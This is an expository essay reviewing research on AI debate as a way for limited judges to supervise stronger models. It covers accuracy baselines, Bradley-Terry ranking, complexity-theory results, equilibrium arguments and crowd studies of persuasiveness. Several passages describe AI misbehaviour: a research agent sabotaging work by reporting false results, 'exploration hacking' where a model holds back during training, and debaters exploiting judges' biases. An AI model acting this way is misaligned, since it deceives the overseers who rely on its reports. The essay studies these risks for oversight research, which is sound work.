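# Does Ranking the Arguments of Both Sides Reveal the Truth? Debate, Judges and Accuracy

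## How a question is decided by comparing arguments

In debate-style deliberation, two sides argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who may know little about the matter decides between them. Courts with rival lawyers work roughly like this. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue in front of a human, and researchers have since also studied the method as a way to supervise models whose answers a person could not check unaided. Both uses assume that the side that argues better usually has the right answer, an assumption that is hard to test.

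*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tests the procedure on short detective stories. In one of them, "The Diamond Necklace", a rich hostess leaves a necklace on her bed during a dinner party and finds it gone after her guests have left. Two language models then argue about who took it. One accuses Fiona Duncan, who brought a purse and wore pointed heels of the kind that dent a thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, a loud man in a baggy suit with very large pockets. Each model first recounts the evening using the facts that help its side, then makes its accusation in a second speech and gives a rebuttal in a third. Neither model may invent evidence.

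The judge is a person recruited online who reads only the six speeches, never the story. They choose the side they think accuses the real culprit, and earn an extra $0.50 if they are right. The culprit is Fiona. The pockets are a misleading clue, because the hostess had hung the colonel's coat in a closet when he arrived. The researchers analysed the written explanations of 50 judges of this story, 33 of whom chose correctly. Of the 34 who reasoned from physical evidence such as the heel marks, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the other 16.

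The two models in this case are the *debaters*. The researchers assigned their sides, so a debater may argue for an answer it wouldn't otherwise give. The model accusing Fiona is the *true side*. *Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, so a judge who flips a coin between two suspects would average 50%.

### Better than what?

An accuracy figure for debate means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is *direct answering*, in which the judge answers without seeing any arguments. The other common one is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues unopposed for one answer. In the standard version, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced this baseline, and the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes it as a stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common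 training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that rate well. Consultancy also resembles ordinary chatbot use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as the judge.

Consultancy is easy to beat when a coin flip decides whether the consultant argues for the right answer. If a judge always believes the consultant, its accuracy is exactly 50%, however good the consultants are. If it agrees with the consultant 90% of the time, its accuracy can be at most 60%, because even if it accepts every correct consultant, it must also accept 80% of the wrong ones to agree that often. The same talk mentions an AI judge in an influential early experiment that sided with the consultant about 90% of the time.

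Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that a win for debate over this kind of consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. That is worth knowing, but it does not show that the back-and-forth of debate contributed to the win.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) compared debate with progressively stronger baselines. The debaters could read a short story, but the judge saw only the passages they quoted. With a single consultant, judge accuracy was 68%. Averaging the judge's scores from two separate consultancies, one for each answer, raised it to 72%. Accuracy was 75% when the judge saw both consultants' speeches together, though neither consultant had seen the other's, and 77% with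 full debate. Debate therefore improved accuracy by nine points over a single consultant, but by only two over showing both consultants' speeches together. Most of the nine-point gain came from giving the judge both cases, and rebuttal added little in this experiment.

Direct answering is too easy to beat when the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot, because a judge with no arguments is mostly guessing and almost any quotation from the source will help. It is a much fairer test when the judge can see the whole problem. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat direct answering when the text was hidden from the judge, but had little or no advantage when the judge could see everything.

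Consultancy can also change from a very easy baseline to a hard one if the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct. Kenton and colleagues studied this version, called *open consultancy*. On their text-only tasks without a hidden source, the consultant model picked the right answer 84% of the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would therefore score 84%, while the same judge would score 50% if a coin flip decided which answer the consultant defended.

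A fourth option is to ask judges for their answer before the debate and again afterwards. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% to 70.1% accuracy with debate, while accuracy in a separate consultancy condition ended at 60.0%. Debate's gain was therefore about seven points over the judges' starting accuracy and ten over consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found the reverse pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Debate took human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of about sixteen points over their starting accuracy but only about nine over consultancy. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic, which left a lot of room to improve. Both ways of measuring the gain are valid, but a claim such as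 "debate adds ten points" is incomplete without the baseline.

### A verdict, a better argument, a ranking

Judges in this literature have different jobs. In the necklace study, they decide who took the necklace, and their verdict is either right or wrong. A judge at a debating contest chooses the better argument, and could consistently think that the colonel's accuser made the stronger speech but that Fiona took the necklace.

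People switch, without noticing, between judging which side is right and judging which side argued better. Liu and colleagues explicitly told their judges to find the culprit, but of 242 written explanations, 13 dealt only with the quality of the arguments and another 28 mixed that with the question of guilt. Other studies deliberately ask for the better argument. Raters in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) had to say which speaker was more persuasive, which is a suitable question for a study of persuasion.

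To rank many arguments or debaters from best to worst, researchers collect judgments of which of two is better and compute the ranking from those, because nobody can compare a thousand arguments at once. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics, for which crowd workers made 13,952 such comparisons.

The usual tool for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*. It gives each item *i* a strength score *s_i* and sets the probability that *i* beats *j* at

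P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j)).

Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(s_i) shows that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores. If two items have equal scores, each wins half the time. If *i* is one point ahead, it wins 73% of the time, and if it is two points ahead, it wins 88% of the time. The difference *s_i* − *s_j* is the *log-odds* that *i* wins, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. To rank the items, a computer searches for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. This formula is also standard in training AI models on human preferences, where the items are a model's candidate answers.

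*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what the formula assumes. One number must capture everything relevant about an item. Only the difference between two items' numbers may affect the result. The choices must be independent of one another, with no quirks specific to particular judges. Preferences must also be consistent, so that if *a* tends to beat *b* and *b* tends to beat *c*, then *a* tends to beat *c*.

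Arguments can easily break that last rule. Suppose judges prefer a physical clue to an alibi, an alibi to a motive, and a motive to a physical clue. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, but the computer will return three scores anyway. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that, for *n* items, the model has only n−1 free numbers to describe n(n−1)/2 win probabilities, one for each pair. For ten arguments, that is nine numbers for 45 probabilities.

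A more basic limit is that the formula does not take truth into account. A score measures how often an item wins with the particular judges who compared it. If those judges like big pockets, the big-pockets argument gets a high score, and more comparisons will make that score more precise but no more relevant to the theft.

### Truth and skill in one sum

Still, we can use the model to state simply what debate needs to work. Each debater has a skill score, and the debater on the true side gets a bonus *t*. This bonus is the *truth advantage*, which is how much having the correct answer improves a debater's chances of winning when skill is held equal. The log-odds that the true side wins are then *t* plus the true side's skill score minus the other side's.

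Suppose, using invented numbers, that *t* = 1. Between equally skilled debaters, the true side then wins 73% of the time. Now suppose one debater is better by 2 points, and a coin flip determines which side that debater defends. If the better debater defends the true side, the log-odds that the truth wins are 1 + 2 = 3, and it wins 95% of the time. If the better debater defends the false side, the log-odds are 1 − 2 = −1, and the truth wins 27% of the time. On average, the truth wins 61% of the time.

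| Skill gap | True side wins if it has the better debater | True side wins if it has the worse debater | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The truth advantage is the same in every row. The bottom row shows only 55% because skill outweighs the effect of truth, not because judges barely respond to the truth. With a skill gap of 2, the truth advantage would have to be nearly twice as large to get back to 73%.

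This is one reason AI debate experiments so often pit a model against a copy of itself, which removes the gap. Another remedy is to hold the debate twice, with the sides swapped. If the two verdicts are independent, then in the illustration with a gap of 2 they agree on an answer only 29% of the time, but when they agree, they are right 88% of the time. In the other 71% of cases, the better debater usually wins from both sides, so the verdicts indicate who argues better but leave the question open.

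Researchers use swaps like this to measure skill. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), for example, averages each debater's win rate over both positions. Kenton and colleagues rated each debater as two players, one who always defends the correct answer and one who always defends the incorrect one. The difference between the two ratings estimates the truth advantage, and it was positive for all the debaters they tested.

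The side that is right may have a truth advantage because it generally has more and better arguments to choose from, as Heckett and Conitzer (2025) suggest in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their example, a politician asks two economists whether past rises in the minimum wage helped or hurt productivity. One economist could truthfully cite 32 supporting cases and the other only 8, but the politician has time to check just four from each. Both can supply four, so counting cases doesn't help the politician decide. However, the politician can rank all possible cases in an arbitrary order, announce the ranking in advance, and side with whoever produces the higher-ranked case. In a simplified version where each economist submits a single case, the one with 32 holds the top-ranked case 80% of the time, which corresponds to a truth advantage of about 1.4. The size of *t*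 therefore depends partly on the judge's rule, and under a bad rule even a large imbalance in the evidence may not help the judge.

The toy model also treats *t* as a fixed number, which is surely too simple. It could be large for one question, zero for another, and even negative if the false answer sounds more plausible than the true one.

### Three views

The most optimistic view is that the true side tends to win when both sides get a proper hearing. A false case has weak points, a capable opponent has a strong incentive to find them, and the judge only has to recognise a flaw once the opponent has pointed it out. On this view, the truth advantage is positive, and better debaters should make it larger.

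Sceptics argue that judges are persuaded by fluency, confidence, length and agreement with what they already think, and that a debater can supply all of these for either answer. If so, ranking the arguments measures how persuasive the debaters are, and training models to win debates will mostly make them better at persuading judges.

According to the conditional view, the true side has a real advantage when the dispute depends on a quotation, a calculation or another step the judge can check. That advantage shrinks or disappears when the judge cannot assess the deciding step, even if both debaters are brilliant.

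These views differ on questions that evidence can address. Is it harder to defend a false claim than to expose one when the debaters are equally able? Does debate still help when the judge can see the whole problem but can't solve it? How much do prior beliefs and rhetorical tricks affect a verdict, and does a panel of judges correct the resulting errors or repeat them? When debaters train against a judge for a long time, does the judge's accuracy rise along with their win rate?

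## The view that the true side wins when both sides are heard

The optimistic view rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei made central to their 2018 proposal for OpenAI. They added that experiments are needed to find out whether this holds in a particular setting.

An informal game played at OpenAI illustrates the idea. Two debaters look at a photograph of a cat, which the judge can't see. Alice truthfully says it is a cat, and Bob has to argue that it is a dog. Alice draws a thin rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the spot is a blade of it. Alice answers that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit the rest of the picture, and eventually the two disagree about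 a single pixel. Each debater may reveal one real pixel per game, so Alice reveals that one and wins. The honest player tended to win these games, even though OpenAI usually slowed down the judge's questions to give the liar a chance, but nobody published a count of wins and losses.

Bob might lose because most people find it tiring to invent lies and keep them consistent, or because this lie has no good defence, however skilled the liar. Only the second reason would carry over to AI systems. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but language models did not. One possible explanation is that people struggle with deliberate deception. The results suggest that the optimistic view can't rely on models being bad at lying, though the experiment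 didn't test what happens when an opponent can answer back.

### The rules of the game

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "choose the debater who said the most useful true thing". The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one debater's gain is the other's loss, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating.

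In training, a model plays this game many times against a copy of itself, and each result adjusts the model towards whatever won. After training, users can skip the argument and take the model's opening answer, because it has learned to give answers it could defend.

Unlike the debaters in the necklace study, these debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. They earn no reward specifically for fooling the judge. In its own tests, however, OpenAI assigned one side to a liar, reasoning that if an honest debater beats every liar, a debater free to choose will learn to be honest.

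That reasoning depends on a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the central claim is true and the debaters are equally able. A debater that lies will lose to one that tells the truth and exposes the lie, so it does better by switching to the truth. Two honest debaters have no such reason to switch. The hope is that in every equilibrium both sides tell the truth as convincingly as they can. For the proposal to work, training must also find such an equilibrium, and the resulting models must be about as capable as models trained without debate, because otherwise developers might not use debate.

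### One line of argument instead of all of them

OpenAI's first example is a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may feel certain after each statement and be wrong each time, so the debate continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii later, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska. The judge sees only the objections that the debaters thought most likely to decide the matter, not a full list of each place's advantages.

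A small invented example of the proposal's method, counting prime numbers, shows more exactly how a disagreement narrows. Suppose the judge can add and can test whether one small number is prime, but has no time to count all the primes from 1 to 64. There are 18, but Alice claims there are 19. The rules require her to split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob then picks the half he disputes.

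| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits her count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 18 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 7 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 3 | 2 in 49–56, 2 in 57–64 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 49–52, 1 in 53–56 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 | 0 in 49–50, 1 in 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 0 | 1 at 51, 0 at 52 |

Alice must now claim that 51 is prime. The judge sees that 51 is 3 × 17, and Alice loses. She could have hidden the extra prime elsewhere, but her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one would still be false. If she had said 18 at the start, Bob would have had no winning challenge. Doubling the range adds one more split, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion needs about 30 splits.

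All the possible challenges form a tree, with 64 single numbers at the ends of its branches. The judge checked only one of them, which is enough because Bob chose the route to it. If Alice's count contains an error, a capable Bob will lead the judge to it. If even his best route reaches no error, there is probably none. Similarly, an amateur who can't evaluate a single move by two Go professionals can still watch them play, count the score at the end, and see who is probably the better player.

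Bob has to know which half is false. If neither debater can locate the flaw, Alice's argument is obfuscated and this method fails.

Accumulated evidence is also harder to handle than a sum. The case against a suspected thief may rest on several weak clues, and refuting one shouldn't clear the suspect. OpenAI suggests making debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the debater has overstated it. But people find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, and OpenAI leaves the question of whether such debates work to experiments.

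### What a limited judge could decide

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need, makes this idea precise. It describes a limited judge by how the number of steps the judge can take grows with the length *n* of the question. For a judge limited to *polynomial time*, that number grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Such a judge can't try every combination of *n* yes-or-no choices when the question is long, because that takes 2ⁿ steps, which is about a million for *n* = 20 and a trillion for *n* = 40.

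The questions such a judge can answer alone make up the class P. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check in polynomial time. For example, the judge may be far from able to solve an enormous sudoku, but if an adviser hands over a completed grid, the judge can quickly check the rows, columns and boxes. One adviser who supplies a proof therefore extends the judge's range from P to NP.

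Other questions don't seem to have short proofs. If someone claims that the first player can force a win in some long game, it doesn't help much to see a good opening move, because the judge would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Written as a formula, with *q* for the question and *H* for the judge's verdict, the claim is

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

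The formula means that there is a statement x₀ such that, for every reply x₁, there is a statement x₂, and so on, after which the judge rules "yes". A debate has the same structure. Alice picks the statement for each "there is" (∃), and Bob picks the statement for each "for every" (∀). If the formula is true, Alice can win whatever Bob does, and if it is false, Bob can win whatever Alice does.

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A textbook theorem shows that every question in PSPACE has a formula of this kind with polynomially many turns. Debate with optimal play on both sides therefore lets a polynomial-time judge answer any question in PSPACE. These questions include the prime count and perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. PSPACE contains all of NP, and researchers generally believe that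 it is far larger, though nobody has proved it. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge need not read the whole transcript, and the number of places it must consult can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the question's length.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move, and that the judge never makes a mistake on the final claim. It also lets us choose a judge to suit the problem, which we can't fully do with human judges. OpenAI called the result an analogy and didn't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE. The theorem does show that a weak judge doesn't automatically limit supervision to weak answers. Later theorems allow for debaters with limited computing power, but on narrower classes of problem. In one of these, from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* by Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), honesty is the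 best strategy for both sides.

In the prime-counting debate, nobody showed the judge that there are 11 primes between 1 and 32. The judge accepted the figure because Bob did not challenge it. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that this makes sense only if the judge also assumes that at least one debater is honest. If the judge instead weighs each claim on its merits, without assuming that unchallenged claims are true, debate helps with questions in NP but not with all of PSPACE.

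### An early test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 couldn't debate well enough for a serious test, so OpenAI tested debate with images instead. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few non-black pixels. It classified 59.4% of digits correctly from six such pixels chosen at random, and 48.2% from four.

In the debate version, two agents saw the whole image. One had to argue for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. After naming their digits, they took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six in total. The judge picked whichever of the two digits its classifier scored higher. The agents had full access to the judge and simulated 10,000 continuations before choosing each pixel. OpenAI tried all nine wrong digits for every image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded.

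| Pixels the judge sees | Random pixels | Debate, liar names a digit first | Debate, liar need not name a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The last column is the closest comparison with random pixels, because the judge again chose among all ten digits, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. Debate still helped, but much less. With four pixels, no commitment and the honest agent moving first, accuracy was 51.0%, hardly better than with random pixels. Most of the large gain with four pixels therefore depended on making the liar commit to one claim, which also trapped Alice in the prime-counting game.

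This was an easy case for debate, since a liar could pick misleading pixels but couldn't fake one, whereas nearly every statement in a spoken debate could be false. An image of a 5 will usually contain more pixels that suggest a 5 than suggest any other digit. The judge was especially likely to accept that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The honest agent could have refuted the 8 by showing a black pixel where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules allowed only non-black ones. So the honest agent lost most often when it couldn't present the decisive evidence.

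### Would competition really produce honest debaters?

Even if lies are hard to defend, training might not end with honest debaters. One reason is that both answers may be false. If the question is where to go on holiday, and Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, the best destination could be Hawaii. An optimist can reply that this isn't an equilibrium, because either debater would gain by saying Hawaii at the start. That reply works if the debaters choose their own answers and can find the best one. If somebody else assigns them two false answers, the judge can only pick the one that is better defended. A yes-or-no question avoids this problem if it has a definite answer, but some questions, such as "Are viruses alive?", may not have one.

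OpenAI wanted judges to reward debaters who admit that a question can't be settled and successfully argue that it can't. Otherwise, a debater facing such a question has to bluff. But if "nobody can know" always wins, debate is useless, and a judge can't easily tell when a debater has given up too soon.

Successful training could also remove the pressure that made the first speaker honest. Suppose the first speaker has learned to give the right answer almost every time, and the second speaker must give a different one. The second speaker's answer will then almost always be wrong. A sensible judge will notice this and start siding with the first speaker, whatever the second one says, so the first speaker can lie without being punished.

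The designers of a debate can address this by concealing who spoke first, or by assigning sides with a coin flip, so that the judge learns nothing from a speaker's position. They can also narrow what the judge rules on. In the prime-counting debate, the only question left is whether 51 is prime, so it doesn't matter who seems reliable. This seems a good reply for disputes that narrow to a checkable claim before time runs out. In other disputes, the judge has to decide how much to believe claims that nobody has demonstrated, so a speaker's reputation matters again.

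The debaters may also forget how to expose lies. OpenAI described a possible cycle in which both become honest, lose this skill because they no longer encounter lies, and are then beaten for a while by a copy that has started lying again. In other games, training against older versions of the model sometimes prevents such cycles, but not always.

A more basic problem is that honesty may be only one of several equilibria. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* assumes that every bad argument has a *defeater*, an explanation of what is wrong with it that convinces the judge. Honest play is then stable, since anyone who cheats gets caught. But good arguments may have fake defeaters that the judge finds just as convincing at first. In that case, a debater who doesn't know whether opponents are honest can't tell whether true statements are safer than false ones, and dishonest play may also be stable.

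The essay puts rough numbers on this using a different scoring rule. A debater gets 1 point for convincingly refuting the previous statement, loses 2 if the opponent then convincingly refutes that refutation, and scores 0 for conceding. A debater who has spotted a lie will therefore speak up only if a successful refutation is at least twice as likely as a successful fake reply to it. After discussion with a reader, the author conceded that if a convincing fake reply is always available, the judge can't distinguish an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. I think the optimistic view depends most on this point, because it requires both that every lie have a refutation and that true statements be harder than false ones to "refute" in the eyes of the actual judge.

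Optimists sometimes compare debate to an efficient market, where competition pushes the price of a good down to the cost of producing one more. By analogy, competition should push debaters towards the best available arguments. But a market responds to what buyers want, even when they are mistaken. If everyone expects a lollipop to be three times as enjoyable as it is, a perfectly efficient market will produce too many lollipops. Debaters would likewise supply whatever persuades the judge, so a consistent error by the judge would shape their arguments.

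The lollipop analogy is too pessimistic in one respect. Lollipop makers have little reason to tell buyers that lollipops are disappointing, but a debater gains directly by correcting a mistake that helps its opponent. Whether this incentive is enough depends on the judge. As OpenAI acknowledged, debaters will probably learn to target a judge's existing beliefs. This helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and does harm otherwise.

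### The claim in a safety case

In 2018, the claim about lying was a hypothesis to test. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what else would have to be true before a developer could rely on it. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their safety case is for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then reset.

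Their argument has four steps. First, debate training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the game. Second, at any such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases. Third, that share stays small in use because training by debate continues. Fourth, so few errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome. The idea that lies lose to refutations supports only the second step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which sets out the debate format intended in the sketch, uses a similarly strict standard, under which a format succeeds only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. A format that met this standard would avoid the problem of a second, dishonest equilibrium.

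The sketch needs several further assumptions:

- The model must not hold back during training. It might avoid trying a strong counterargument, for instance, so that training never reinforces it. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking* and say that they don't yet know how to rule it out.
- Obfuscated arguments must not be a winning strategy.
- Human judgments, or a model's imitation of them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.
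- Small changes in the probabilities of the supporting claims must not change the overall answer. Where they would, the format gives no answer, which makes it less useful but not unsafe.
- The setting must be one in which a few bad outputs can do only limited damage.

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for safety on this basis, though they hope better techniques will change that.

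Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested the first step by training two copies of a language model with about one billion parameters on questions about long passages. One copy broke an answer into supporting claims, and the other estimated how likely each claim was to be true. A stronger model checked the final claims. The training did not produce truthful reasoning. The models either exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into play that gave the judge no useful information. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between what the game rewards and what training can find, and not just to the size of the models. Their experiment can't settle that, since it used only very small models, and even before training the estimating model sometimes failed to give a valid probability. It does show that a proof about equilibria doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

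## The view that judges reward persuasion, not truth

The optimistic view depends on judges rewarding the true side. Sceptics reply that arguing well is weak evidence of being right.

For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia because it has a lake" is a bad argument for a true conclusion. Someone arguing for Sydney could mention its size, its harbour and its importance to the economy, and would sound much better informed. A judge who already knows the answer can ignore these points, but debate is meant to help judges who don't.

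### What people reward in an argument

Researchers usually measure the quality of arguments by asking a crowd. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, took 16,927 pairs of short arguments from two debating websites. Five people chose the more convincing argument in each pair, or called a tie, and wrote down their reason.

In one pair, both arguments supported compulsory physical education in schools. One included the claim that 112,000 people had died so far in 2011 from a lack of physical activity, and the other was a complaint about the children of rich parents. Four of the five raters preferred the argument with the death toll, and one of them praised its use of statistics. The fifth called it a tie because neither argument cited evidence. Raters did not have to check the number and were instructed not to judge whether the position was true, so an invented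 number would have worked just as well.

Habernal and Gurevych read 200 of the explanations to see what raters cared about. Many praised an argument for giving reasons, examples or an outside source, or for explaining its logic clearly. Others mentioned a moral point of view or a calmer tone. Their follow-up paper, *What makes a convincing argument?*, used about 26,000 explanations to label the strengths and flaws of arguments in 9,111 pairs.

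Most of these criteria are sensible, and they don't just reflect one crowd's taste. According to *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (2018), other researchers found that such comparisons correlate with ratings derived from theories of good argument. People who are right probably find it easier to cite a source. But the sceptics argue that a fluent writer can also supply examples, statistics and a calm tone for a wrong answer.

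IBM researchers built two larger collections while working on software that sorts arguments contributed by the public. Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, showed people pairs of arguments and asked which one most people would prefer, which is a question about popularity. They also showed people single arguments and asked whether they would recommend that a friend use each one in a speech, regardless of their own opinion. Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*, asked raters the same question about speeches for 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. An argument that high interest rates on payday loans trap people in debt scored 1, the maximum. A badly spelled argument for subsidising student loans scored 0.05. Bad spelling makes an argument less suitable for a speech, but it has no bearing on whether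 the subsidy is a good idea.

In both collections, the two arguments in each pair supported the same side. Habernal and Gurevych chose this design because people find it hard to set their own beliefs aside. These comparisons can therefore be used to identify the best argument for compulsory physical education, but not to determine whether physical education should be compulsory.

Raters often disagree, even about quality. A common measure of agreement is *Cohen's kappa*,

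κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 if two raters agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. For single arguments, Toledo and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.1, and Gretz and colleagues found 0.12. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, 0.12 would mean that two raters agreed 56% of the time. The raters were not simply careless, because their kappa was 0.83 when they had to say which side an argument supported.

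Raters agreed more when they compared pairs, with a kappa of 0.42. Part of the improvement came from the choice of pairs, since Toledo and colleagues used only arguments whose individual scores already differed by at least 0.2. When new raters judged 500 of the pairs a few months later, their results had a correlation of 0.81 with the original ones. Cycles, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent, were rare. Of the 892 triplets the researchers could check, 96.2% were in a consistent order.

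So a crowd can produce a ranking that another crowd would largely reproduce, including any shared weakness for unsourced death tolls.

### Twenty-two debaters and two rankings

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Jordan Robinson and colleagues ranked 22 debaters twice, once by crowd opinion and once by formal rules of dialogue. Thirteen were computer science undergraduates, and nine were AI systems made from three language models in three versions each. The basic version was a single model with instructions. The second divided the work among several *agents*, copies of the model with separate jobs, including one that picked the most persuasive sentences. The third also looked up relevant arguments in a database.

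These debaters held 192 debates about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare, with one side arguing from the left and the other from the right. In 144 debates both sides were AI systems, in 36 a student faced an AI system, and in 12 both were students.

Under the formal rules, a debate is a sequence of moves, such as making a claim, asking why, giving a reason, conceding or retracting. A debater loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own. The debate was a draw if nobody had lost after 40 turns, or after 30 minutes when a student took part.

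Each person in the crowd read only two four-turn excerpts from different debates and compared two speakers arguing from the same political side. Seven people judged each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts, for a total of 9,702 judgments. Robinson and colleagues fitted one Bradley-Terry model to these judgments and another to the formal results.

| AI system | Place with the crowd | Place under formal rules |
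|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, agents and database | 1 | 13 |
| Grok 3, agents and database | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-4o, basic | 3 | 4 |
| Grok 3, agents | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, agents | 5 | 11 |
| Mistral Medium, agents and database | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Medium, agents | 7 | 8 |
| Mistral Medium, basic | 8 | 2 |
| Grok 3, basic | 9 | 12 |

The crowd ranked AI systems in all of the top nine places. Under the formal rules, a student whom the crowd had ranked fifteenth won, and the crowd's two favourites dropped to thirteenth and fourteenth. The two rankings differed on the order of 38.1% of all pairs of debaters, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated rankings. Debaters moved an average of 5.5 places between the two rankings, which is 50.4% of the largest possible average. For unrelated rankings, the average would be about 7.3 places.

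Robinson and colleagues conclude that language models dominate on persuasiveness but fall sharply on logic. The table shows a smaller drop. Under the formal rules, six of the AI systems fell in the ranking and three rose. The AI systems placed eighth on average and the students fourteenth, though the two groups were no longer cleanly separated.

Individual members of the crowd agreed little with each other. Their *Krippendorff's alpha* was only 0.188, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Still, a ranking from left-leaning raters alone differed from the whole crowd's on just 3% of pairs of debaters, and one from right-leaning raters alone differed on 10.8%. The 3% figure is low partly because left-leaning raters supplied about half of all the judgments.

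A more serious weakness of the formal ranking is that each AI debater, rather than a neutral referee, decided whether it had lost by conceding or retracting its claim. A debater that rarely admitted doing either was therefore hard to beat. The basic version of Mistral Medium, which came second, also never debated a student.

Neither ranking measures truth, because the topic had no correct answer. The experiment supports the sceptics' claim that impressing a crowd is different from successfully defending a position under rules of argument. It can't show whether either one leads a judge towards or away from the truth.

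### Better written, but less likely to win

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* found a similar split within individual models. The study asked four language models for their opinions on 300 questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model stuck to its own answer when the question was reworded. The models then debated one another, each defending both answers, and a weaker model judged.

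All four did better when they defended their own answer. The researchers then had another AI model compare pairs of individual arguments from the debates. The same debater had written both arguments in each pair, one for its own opinion and one against it, and the rater didn't know which was which. The rater found the arguments against the debater's opinion clearer and more relevant, and they tended to contain more evidence.

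Both findings can hold because the debate judge had to choose an answer to a dilemma, while the model that compared single arguments was rating the writing. On average, the judge chose the same answer to a given dilemma in about 85% of debates, whoever was arguing, which suggests that it had its own opinion. Models trained on similar text may well share many opinions. If so, debaters who defended their own answer were often defending the judge's answer too, and could win without writing better. A debater with the less plausible answer may need more explanation and evidence to make a case at all, so it may write the better argument and still lose.

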